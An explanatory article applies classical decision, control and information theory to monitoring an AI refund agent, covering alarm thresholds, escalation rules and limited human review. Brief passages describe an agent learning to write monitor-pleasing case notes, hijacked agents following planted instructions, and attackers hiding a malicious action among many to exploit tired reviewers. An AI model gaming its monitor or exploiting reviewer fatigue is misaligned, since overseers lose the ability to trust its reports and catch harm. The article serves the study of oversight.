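# Classical decision, control and information theory in the oversight of AI systems

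## What do statistics, control and information theory offer to someone overseeing an AI system?

Overseeing an AI system means noticing when it goes wrong and correcting it. Statisticians and engineers developed much of the mathematics for this between the 1920s and the 1940s, for use in telephone factories, wartime research and communication lines. Statistical decision theory deals with choosing an action when the evidence is uncertain. Statistical process control deals with detecting a change in something that varies anyway. Control theory covers systems that correct themselves by measuring their own output. Information theory provides ways to measure uncertainty and how much one observation reduces uncertainty about something else. Researchers now propose using all four for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

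Suppose a shop receives about 1,000 refund requests a day and puts an AI agent (a language model that can look things up and take actions as well as write) in charge of them. The agent reads each customer's message, checks the order, and approves or refuses the refund. A small team is the overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for noticing and correcting the system's failures.

### The oversight loop

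*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a loop with four steps. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against their goals, decide what to do, and intervene. The intervention changes the system and therefore what they observe next.

On Monday the shop's logs show that the agent approved three quarters of refund requests, where it normally approves half. The team has to judge whether that is a problem, because a faulty batch of kettles would produce the same rise and every one of those refunds would be correct. If the team sees a problem, it can reverse individual refunds, send large ones to a person, or switch the agent off. Tuesday's logs will then partly reflect what the team did on Monday. Customers who learn that a person checks every refund above $200 may start claiming $190.

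The same loop can run at several speeds. An employee who reverses one refund works in real time, while a developer who studies a month of decisions and retrains the agent works on the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues add a layer for compliance, which at the shop might mean someone who checks refusals against consumer law. They also warn that people who are responsible for oversight but lack the power to prevent harm provide only an illusion of control. Their framework is conceptual. They filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which tests whether the template is usable but not whether it reduces harm. The older mathematics can't give the team the authority to switch anything off, but it is much more exact about watching and deciding.

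### What each tradition contributes

Before asking why approvals rose, the team needs to know whether the rise exceeds their usual variation. Walter Shewhart worked on this problem at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the control chart dates from 1924. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) begins with the observation that if you write the letter a repeatedly, no two copies will match. A controlled process also varies, but past experience lets us predict the limits of its variation. Variation within those limits comes from many small "chance causes" that are not worth investigating. A point outside them suggests an "assignable cause" that someone can find and remove.

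Shewhart compared a year of inspection records for two products. Each had about 3% of pieces defective in its worst month. That figure fell outside the limits for one product, of which inspectors checked roughly 480 pieces a month, but inside them for the other, of which they checked roughly 150, because small samples vary more. The limits come from a baseline, a record of normal behaviour used to judge new behaviour. Shewhart thought any such limits had to be justified by working in practice, not by "a fine ancestry of highbrow statistical theorems". His evidence was that the average share of defectives across some thirty telephone items fell from 1.4% to 0.8% between 1923–24 and 1926, as engineers traced and removed assignable causes. This before-and-after difference has other possible explanations, but it is the kind of practical evidence he asked for.

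Any such limit can lead to two kinds of error, rejecting a true hypothesis or accepting a false one, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built a theory of testing around them. Suppose 20 of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions are wrong, so the base rate (how often the event occurs among all cases) is 2%. The team installs a monitor, a procedure that turns observations of the agent into a score or an alarm. It flags 16 of the 20 wrong decisions and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Its power, the probability of an alarm when something is wrong, is therefore 80%, and its false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong, is 5%. A more sensitive setting would catch some of the four missed cases but also flag more correct decisions.

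The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on the consequences of each. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the choice to the old problem of how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, and left it to the investigator. They described a test as a "rule of behaviour" that keeps mistakes rare in the long run. It gives no assurance that any particular flagged refund was wrong.

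The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, between two fully specified possibilities, no rule with the same false alarm rate has more power than one that raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold. This ratio is the probability of the data if something is wrong, divided by their probability if nothing is. Suppose a bad software update would push the agent's approval rate from 50% to 75%. Each approval then has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each refusal 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If requests are independent, the ratios multiply, so eight approvals and two refusals give 1.5⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 6.4. That record is 6.4 times as probable after the bad update as it is when the agent is working normally. To specify both possibilities fully, the shop's team would have to know beforehand how a bad update changes the approval rate, and usually it won't.

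A test of this sort is run once, on a sample of fixed size. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, traces the alternative, sequential analysis, to the Second World War, when Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group and met a decision problem that led Abraham Wald to develop it. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) described a procedure in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after each observation and uses it to decide whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation.

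The tally grows faster the more the bad behaviour differs from the normal behaviour. In bits (base-2 logarithms), each approval adds 0.585 and each refusal subtracts 1. After the bad update three quarters of decisions are approvals, so the average gain is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits per request. This average is the KL divergence of the bad behaviour from the normal one, which is the mean evidence per observation for telling the two distributions apart. Reaching 10 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, takes roughly 53 requests, or a little over an hour at the shop. If the update raises approvals only to 55%, the KL divergence drops to about 0.007 bits and the same evidence takes nearly 1,400 requests, or a day and a third. This wait between a harmful change and the alarm, measured in time or number of cases, is called the detection delay.

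Two methods developed from the running tally are in use now. The CUSUM chart adds up small departures from a baseline. The e-process is a running measure of evidence that rarely grows large if nothing is wrong, however long the monitoring continues. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes using it to track whether a deployed model has exceeded a permitted level of risk. For language models, the scores used in such a tally can come from safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that predict whether a prompt or an answer is harmful.

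Information theory can measure how much a monitor's flags reduce uncertainty about whether a decision was wrong. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) defines the entropy of a set of probabilities as H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. An even split between approvals and refusals has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 75–25 split has 0.81. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the entropy of whether a given decision is wrong is only 0.14 bits, since anyone who always guesses "no" will be right 98% of the time. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. With a monitor that has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, about 0.09 bits of uncertainty remain once the team knows whether a decision was flagged. The mutual information is therefore about 0.05 bits, a little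 over a third of the original uncertainty.

Shannon stated a limit of information theory on the first page of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", where he set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. An overseer can calculate the mutual information between a flag and a wrong refund only after someone has decided which refunds are wrong.

A feedback controller measures a system's output, compares it with a target and adjusts the input. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, named the joint study of control and communication after the Greek word for steersman. He credited the first significant paper on feedback to James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1868 about governors, the devices that hold an engine to a steady speed. The shop's team uses feedback if it lowers the refund amount above which a person signs off whenever yesterday's error count was high. If the correction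 is too strong, or is based on last month's figures, the shop may swing between approving refunds too easily and keeping a backlog of angry customers waiting.

A language model inside a control loop is harder to oversee because identical prompts can yield different outputs. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) studies a language model that sets the parameters of an ordinary controller. The system keeps a weaker form of stability if the loop already tolerates small disturbances and the model is unlikely enough to make large errors. This guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow and as the intervals between its adjustments lengthen. It holds only under the limit on errors, which someone must establish for the particular model and task. Barrier functions, which are positive inside a safe region and help keep a system there, likewise require someone to describe the region's boundary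 mathematically.

### Why an AI agent is harder to watch than a production line

Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, divided quality control into specifying what is wanted, producing it, and inspecting the product against the specification. His manufacturer makes millions of the same kind of item. The shop has a refund policy, perhaps two pages long, but the agent's response to a message the policy's writers never imagined comes from its training, and there is no specification to inspect that response against. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) gives related reasons why formally verifying language models before release is impractical: their outputs vary, their developers keep updating them, and their internal reasoning is opaque. It instead proposes checks while the system runs, including filters for forbidden patterns and statistical estimates of risk.

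The refund agent's inputs are also open-ended. A press receives sheet metal of a known gauge, but a customer can type anything to the agent, including a message made to look as if it came from the shop's manager.

Labels, the verdicts on whether a decision was right, are also scarce. W. Edwards Deming, who edited Shewhart's 1939 book, remarked in its foreword that a factory statistician soon sees his predictions tested, while in agriculture the test may take years. The refund agent makes decisions at a factory's pace, but its verdicts arrive slowly, as in agriculture. A wrongly refused customer may dispute the card payment six weeks later, or just shop elsewhere.

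The fourth difficulty is that the agent's cases depend on one another. Shannon modelled this kind of dependence in text long ago. He treated a source of messages as a stochastic process, a system that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it, and used this model to generate imitation English. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same description to today's models, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the symbols. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that a token is too small a unit for studying a deployed system. Xie instead treats a whole interaction as one observation, consisting of the prompt or context P, the response R, and the feedback U from a user or a tool. The probability of a response depends on its prompt and on all earlier interactions, and the next prompt may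 depend on them too.

Many statistical guarantees assume that data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. At the shop, this assumption fails when a customer whom the agent refuses comes back with a better story. If the ten requests were exchangeable, two refusals followed by eight approvals would be as probable as eight approvals followed by two refusals. But if a customer is refused twice, then finds a wording that works and shares it with friends, the refusals will come first. The likelihood ratio is 6.4 in either case, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so eight uses of one trick are counted as eight separate pieces of evidence. The factory charts rely on a related assumption. Shewhart's article *Quality Control Charts* describes a controlled product as one in which the remaining causes of variation are "independent of time".

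Xie still sees a use for the classical tools. He or she proposes computing a score from each interaction, for reliability, safety or agreement with later feedback, and raising an alarm the first time a running statistic of those scores crosses a threshold. The monitor should detect changes in how the scores behave given the past. These changes may come from the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools or its refusal policy. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature. Earlier guarantees may then need to be re-established for the new conditions. Xie's short discussion piece makes a good case for how to pose the problem, but it includes no experiments, so trials are needed to show whether a particular monitor works on a particular agent.

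### Three threats to a monitor

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system or monitor and the data it now receives. After Christmas, for example, the shop hears from people who received gifts and have no order number. The agent may handle them worse than ordinary customers. If the team tuned the monitor on summer messages, its false alarm rate could also rise from 5% to 20%, or from 49 false alarms a day to 196. Nobody intends these problems, and fresh data will often fix them.

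Adversarial behaviour is different because a person, or the system itself, works against the monitor. Customers who discover that the monitor flags the phrase "your manager promised" will stop using it. The 80% power that the team measured on last month's wrong refunds then no longer applies, because the customers behind this month's wrong refunds chose their wording to get past the rule. The agent can also work against the monitor. If its developers train it to earn good scores from the monitor, it may learn to write case notes that score well whether or not the refund is justified. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* lists such obfuscation among the things researchers now monitor language models for.

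Opaque failures leave no trace in what the overseer measures. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring degrades when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses customers who write in poor English, and those customers give up without complaining. The log shows a polite refusal and a closed case, just as it does for a correct refusal. If the record is independent of the error, the mutual information between them is zero, and lowering the threshold or monitoring for another year will not raise it. The team would have to collect new data, for instance by calling fifty refused customers a week and asking what happened.

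## When should a monitor's warning lead to action?

When the monitor flags one of the agent's decisions, the shop's team has to decide whether to investigate. The flag may be one of the day's 16 real catches or one of its 49 false alarms, and investigating takes time. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book on perception, separates two things that affect this choice: how well the monitor tells bad cases from good ones, and how much evidence the team should require before acting. Evidence can also build up over many cases, as on a control chart, but here the team must decide about a single case.

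### Sensitivity and the criterion

The theory assumes that every case produces a score and that wrong decisions tend to score higher than correct ones. In the simplest version, both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the alarm threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. If H is the monitor's power and FA its false alarm rate, then

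d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The shop's monitor, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. If the team lowers the threshold until 20% of correct decisions raise an alarm, it will catch 95% of the wrong ones. If it raises the threshold until only 1% do, it will catch 56%. The sensitivity stays the same throughout.

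A single accuracy figure hides this distinction. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark about when to call a tool. The models have almost identical balanced accuracies, at 0.65 and 0.64, but they need opposite corrections because gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

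The researchers then asked 44 open models whether particular actions were worth taking, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine, 18 said yes less often than the evidence warranted, though in some this was partly a preference for the word "No". They could shift a model's criterion by altering its internal activations, or by training it to imitate a copy altered in this way, without significantly changing its sensitivity. Making models more likely to say yes raised accuracy where they had been too cautious and generally lowered it where they had been too eager. A model's criterion on these questions did not predict its criterion on three of four outside benchmarks, so an overseer would have to measure it on the task at hand.

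The best place for the threshold depends on the base rate and the costs. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard result. To maximise expected value, raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = [(1 − P)/P] × [(V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN)],

where P is the base rate and each V is the value of an outcome. The numerator of the second fraction is what a false alarm loses compared with correctly staying silent. The denominator is what a catch gains compared with a miss.

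Suppose it costs the shop $5 to investigate a decision and $100 to let a wrong one stand. A false alarm loses $5 and a catch saves $95, so β* = 49 × 5/95, or about 2.6. The monitor's current threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is close to the optimum. In terms of probability, the rule is to investigate whenever the chance of an error exceeds 5%.

If errors occurred once in 10,000 decisions instead of once in 50, β* would rise to about 526. At that threshold, the same monitor would catch only about 10% of errors. A missed error would have to cost around $18,000 for the present threshold to be worth keeping.

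The criterion can also move unintentionally. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendations and evidence the same but varied the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked its work. The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but they rejected more of the correct recommendations as well, from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed ones. Sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The effect came mainly from three open-weight models, and two Claude Opus models barely changed. Since the review that exposed each error was always visible, the experiment can't show whether a detailed account would help to conceal a subtler error.

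Half of the recommendations in this experiment were wrong. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% were wrong, as in the shop, and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the break-even ratio would be about 735.

### When harmful cases are rare

Suppose that one request in 10,000 leads the agent to do something seriously harmful, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. A monitor detects 99% of these cases and has a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million requests there are 100 harmful cases, of which it flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

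precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)FA],

where π is the base rate.

Tests of agent monitors often contain a far higher share of failures than a deployed system would meet. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested their own detectors for hijacked agents, which follow instructions an attacker has planted in something they read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random hijacked session above a random normal one about 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions hijacked, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were true, ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on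 how many of the normal sessions were hard to classify.

The same problem appears in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). Its detector reached a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on test runs, 87% of which were failures. At a 10% false alarm rate it caught 63% of failures, so its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical behaviour by agents, deals with this by calculating precision at a stated base rate.

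An alarm can be worth investigating even when the monitor's precision is low. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, investigating is worthwhile whenever the harm from a missed case is more than about 100 times the burden of an investigation. But a million requests produce about 10,000 investigations, and that workload tires reviewers.

A second check can reduce the number sharply. Suppose the team investigates only cases that two monitors both flag, and each monitor has the error rates above.

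| Second monitor | Harmful cases flagged, per million requests | Harmless cases flagged, per million requests | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Independent of the first | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Exact copy of the first | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

Two monitors are independent here if, among harmless cases, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same holds for misses among harmful cases. Two language models reading the same transcript could easily fail this condition, since an odd but innocent phrase may trigger both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that monitoring agents inherit the reliability limits of the agents they supervise. A check based on different evidence, such as the warehouse's record of whether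 the parcel came back, is more likely to add information.

Repeated flags from one monitor call for caution, because three flags in one conversation may be little more evidence than one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies a detector for agent calls that leak information. If the detector had flagged each call independently at its nominal 5% rate, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one flag. Only 59% did, because flags clustered in the same episodes.

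### When an agent should ask

An agent that can ask a person for help faces a version of the same choice. Let p be the probability that its decision is right, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong decision, and c_ℓ the cost of asking. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, while asking costs c_ℓ whatever the answer would have been. The agent should therefore ask when (1 − p)c_w > c_ℓ, which rearranges to

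p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

If an error is ten times as bad as asking, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 90% sure. At 85%, the expected loss from acting is 1.5 times the loss from asking, so the agent should ask. At 95%, the expected loss from acting is only half the loss from asking, so it should act. The shop's costs of $5 and $100 give a threshold of 95%, which is equivalent to the 5% rule.

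DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. They also prove that if the agent's estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount, expected cost rises with the size of the bias. For example, an agent that overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points will act when the true probability is only 0.8. With the ten-to-one costs, acting at that probability has twice the expected cost of asking.

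They tested eight models from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted recorded human decisions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic Wikipedia comments and film preferences. The researchers used a fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a secondary check. Each prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint and estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its cases to a person.

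If an error is four times as bad as asking, this level should be 75%. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and Qwen3.5-9B's 56%, so both acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick were at 91% and 92%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate exceeded 100%, which means that, on the fitted line, they would escalate more than half of their cases even if their predictions were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the result. The prompts didn't say how bad an error was compared with asking, so the figures describe the models' default behaviour, not disobedience to an instruction. An organisation that deploys an agent without specifying this will get a default that could be higher or lower than it wants.

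Telling the models the cost ratio helped some of them. Without it, Qwen3.5-9B made the cost-minimising choice in 62.0% of cases. Stating that errors cost four times as much raised this only to 63.9%, and letting the model reason at length without stating the costs left it at 61.9%. Doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with the cost statement alone, and reached 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer.

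The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film data, which they had kept out of its training. When they removed the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. At a cost ratio of four, it then chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. The model had learned the escalation rule but not how to judge its own reliability, which a deployed agent will often have to do without a hint.

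### What a person should do after an alarm

When the monitor's alarm goes to an employee who also looks at the case, the monitor and the employee are both imperfect detectors. Douer and Meyer developed the ResQu model for this arrangement, with autonomous weapons as their main example. The employee starts from the base rate, updates it according to whether the monitor raised an alarm, and puts the result into the formula for β*. This gives one criterion for cases with an alarm and another for cases without one.

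At the shop, the chance that a decision is wrong rises from 2% to about 25% after an alarm and falls to about 0.4% without one. With the same costs as before, β* is about 0.16 after an alarm and about 12 without one. An employee who sees an alarm should therefore investigate unless the details of the case are at least six times as probable for a correct decision as for a wrong one. Without an alarm, the employee should investigate only if the details are at least twelve times as probable for a wrong decision as for a correct one.

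This calculation assumes that the employee has their own evidence, with errors unrelated to the monitor's. The best possible combined sensitivity is then √(d′_human² + d′_monitor²). An employee with a d′ of 1 could raise the shop's d′ from 2.5 to at most 2.7. If the employee reads the same case notes as the monitor, even this small gain may disappear.

The model also measures the person's contribution as the entropy of their action given the monitor's output, divided by the entropy of their action alone. This ratio is 0 if the person always follows the monitor and 1 if their choices are independent of it. A high value doesn't mean good judgement, since someone who ignored the monitor and tossed a coin would score 1.

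*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a laboratory test in which 60 students picked out defective items by the length of a rectangle, with help from an automated classifier. The students generally adjusted their criterion in the right direction, but often not far enough. The largest gap occurred when students with a d′ of 1 used a classifier with a d′ of 2.3. The best strategy would have left them with 12% of the responsibility on this measure, but they took 46%. With the classifier's help, their sensitivity was 2.0, so they would have done better by following the classifier every time. Defects made up 40% of the items and every answer received immediate feedback, so the task was much easier to learn than watching for an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

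### Where the assumptions fail

All of these rules need probabilities that match actual frequencies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a true 78%. But in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments, so subtracting a constant can't correct the errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the most error-prone checker was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

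The escalation rule also assumes that the person asked always answers correctly. If they are wrong with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c_ℓ + hc_w, and the threshold falls to 1 − h − c_ℓ/c_w. When c_w is ten times c_ℓ, a 5% human error rate lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.85.

If the team doesn't know what a particular error will cost, it can use the average cost, provided that expensive errors aren't also more likely. If the agent is least reliable on the largest orders, that condition fails, and the shop could set separate thresholds by order value. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests adjusting thresholds for how critical a task is, whether its actions are reversible and how much risk a session has accumulated, but it offers this as a research direction, not a tested policy.

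The base rate is harder to estimate, because the team learns it mostly from the errors it catches. If the team catches 16 of the 20 daily errors and counts only those, it will estimate a base rate of 1.6% instead of 2%, raise the threshold slightly, and so miss a few more. It will never count errors that leave no trace. An attacker can also raise the base rate overnight by finding a trick that works and using it a thousand times.

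The precision formula works for a new base rate only if the monitor's power and false alarm rate stay the same. These rates can change greatly on new data. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark, and none could rank sessions from another better than chance. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor they had not trained on either benchmark, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the second. But with its own decision rule, its precision there would be only 9.6% if 2% of sessions were hijacked. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the detectors.

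Finally, the rules need a finite number for how bad each harm is. As errors become more harmful, the escalation threshold approaches 1 and the agent asks about everything. If an error is a million times as bad as asking, the agent may act alone only when its chance of being wrong is below one in a million. To confirm an error rate that low with 95% confidence, the team would need about three million comparable cases without a mistake. Minimising average harm also makes sense only if the shop survives the bad cases, and one large enough error could close it. The team can require a person's approval for any action that risks such an error, however confident the agent is.

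## How should limited human review be spent?

So far, the example has assumed that each investigation at the shop costs $5, no matter how many the team carries out. In practice, an employee can read only a limited number of cases in a day, and may read the last ones less carefully than the first. Customers, and perhaps the agent, may also behave differently once they expect someone to check.

### When a review is worth its cost

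A review is worth doing only if its result could change what the team does. Decision theorists measure the benefit of a review by its value of information. This is the expected loss from the best action without the review, minus the expected loss from reviewing first and acting on the result.

About a quarter of the decisions that the shop's monitor flags are wrong. Suppose that leaving a wrong decision in place and reversing a correct one each cost $100. Without a review, the team should let a flagged decision stand, at an expected loss of $25. A reviewer who is always right removes this loss, so the review is worth $25. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time reduces it to $10, so the review is worth $15.

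A reviewer who is right 70% of the time adds no value here, because their verdict never changes what the team should do. Even an objection raises the chance of an error from 25% to only 44%, so the team should still let the decision stand.

About 0.4% of the decisions that the monitor doesn't flag are wrong, so even a perfect review of one saves only about 40 cents on average. The team should still read a few of them at random to estimate how many errors the monitor misses, because that could change where the team sets the threshold.

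The cost of a review also depends on what else the reviewer could be reading. The monitor flags about 65 decisions a day. If the employee has time for 30, the team should pick the ones where a review saves the most. If an error costs the value of the order, a 10% chance of an error on a $900 order (worth $90) comes before a 50% chance of one on a $40 order (worth $20). If the thirtieth case on the list is worth $40 to review, the employee should skip a case worth $30, even though $30 is well above the $5 a review costs. The skipped case would, however, justify paying a second reviewer.

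### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the cases pile up. After ℓ reviews, this person catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews they can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 cases, 90% at the 30th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

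Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model scored the risk of each action, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Dangerous actions below the threshold went through without review. Lowering the threshold let fewer of these through but also lengthened the queue, so more dangerous actions reached the reviewer when the reviewer was tired.

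| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that these figures follow from an assumed fatigue curve and that no human reviewers took part. If C were 125 or more, the same formula would make reviewing everything perfectly safe, so the advice to review less depends on the value of C, which someone would have to measure. The formula also leaves out any recovery from fatigue during breaks.

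The evidence that reviewers tire is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies and first-hand accounts of people supervising automated systems. Users stop paying close attention to approval prompts when they see them repeatedly. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. People who rely on automation for long periods also lose some of the skills they need to step in, so C could shrink over months as well as hours. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software.

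An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. A guard that sent 26% resisted the attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time against either guard.

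### Where to put reviewers in a chain of steps

When a task has several steps, the team also has to decide which of them a person should check. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, estimate the cost from a public log of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. Their rule sends a step to a person if the log has fewer than 50 examples of the same situation, if the sums involved are large, or if the next action is hard to predict. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is 2 bits for an even split among four next actions. The expected cost of a purchase is then

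c_A T + (c_H − c_A)E,

where T is the average number of decisions, E is the average number that go to a person, and c_A and c_H are the costs of a decision by the agent and by a person.

They built a simple simulated agent that always chose the next action that was most common in the first 80% of purchases, and tested it on the remaining 20%. A purchase counted as safely completed if every step the agent took on its own matched the company's records.

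| Entropy above which a person decides | Human decisions per purchase | Purchases safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Suppose a decision costs 10 cents when the agent makes it and $5 when a person does. Lowering the limit from 2.25 to 2 bits then costs about $40 for each additional purchase completed safely. Lowering it further, from 2 to 1.5 bits, costs about $62 for each additional one. A company could compare these figures with the cost of a mishandled purchase.

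The comparison depends on its definition of safety. An action that differs from the records isn't always wrong, and the calculation treats every human decision as correct. The rule also sends unpredictable steps to a person even when both likely actions are harmless, and reviewing those steps has no value. It does show where review would reach the most purchases. In the test, 33 situations made up 13% of decisions, but 69% of purchases passed through at least one of them.

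Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much review a given standard requires. If an agent is right with probability s, and a reviewer reads a share k of its outputs and corrects a share c of the errors in them, the delivered quality is s + (1 − s)ck. To reach a target p, the reviewer must read at least

k = (p − s) / [(1 − s)c].

If an agent is right 55% of the time and a reviewer catches 65% of its errors, the reviewer has to check 85% of outputs to reach a target of 80% accuracy. A target of 85% would require checking 103% of outputs, so no amount of review by this person would be enough. The team would need a better agent or a better reviewer.

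Azevedo advises correcting early steps first, because later agents build on them. The formulas support this more clearly when one output feeds several agents than when the agents work in a single chain. Suppose two agents work in sequence, each right 80% of the time when its input is right, and a reviewer catches 70% of errors. Without review, the final output is right 64% of the time. Reviewing the first agent's work raises this to 75%, but reviewing the final output raises it to 89%. If the first agent instead feeds three others, one early review raises the accuracy of all three final outputs by 11 percentage points each, while one late review raises the accuracy of a single output by 25.

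This comparison assumes that the late reviewer can spot errors carried over from earlier steps as easily as new ones. If the shop's first agent looks up the wrong order, the later steps may all look consistent, and an early check could be the only one likely to find the mistake.

Good reviewers can also make an agent look better than it is by correcting its errors, which Azevedo calls masking. In a partly reconstructed software project, the output of one stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. A team that saw only the 90% might cut back on the reviews that produced it. Azevedo therefore recommends recording results both before and after correction. Most tests of the theory are simulations built on its own assumptions, and the simulated agents never adapt to the reviewer.

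### Checking people who expect to be checked

A customer who is thinking of lying to get a refund may consider the chance of a check. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. Suppose a violator gains 1 if nobody checks and loses 9 if an inspector catches them. If the inspector checks a random share p of cases, the violator's expected gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

If the inspector checks 10% of cases, customers gain nothing on average by cheating, and if the inspector checks more, they do better by being honest. Most of these checks will find nothing wrong, but they are useful because they deter cheating. That benefit is left out when a review is valued only by what it does for the case being reviewed.

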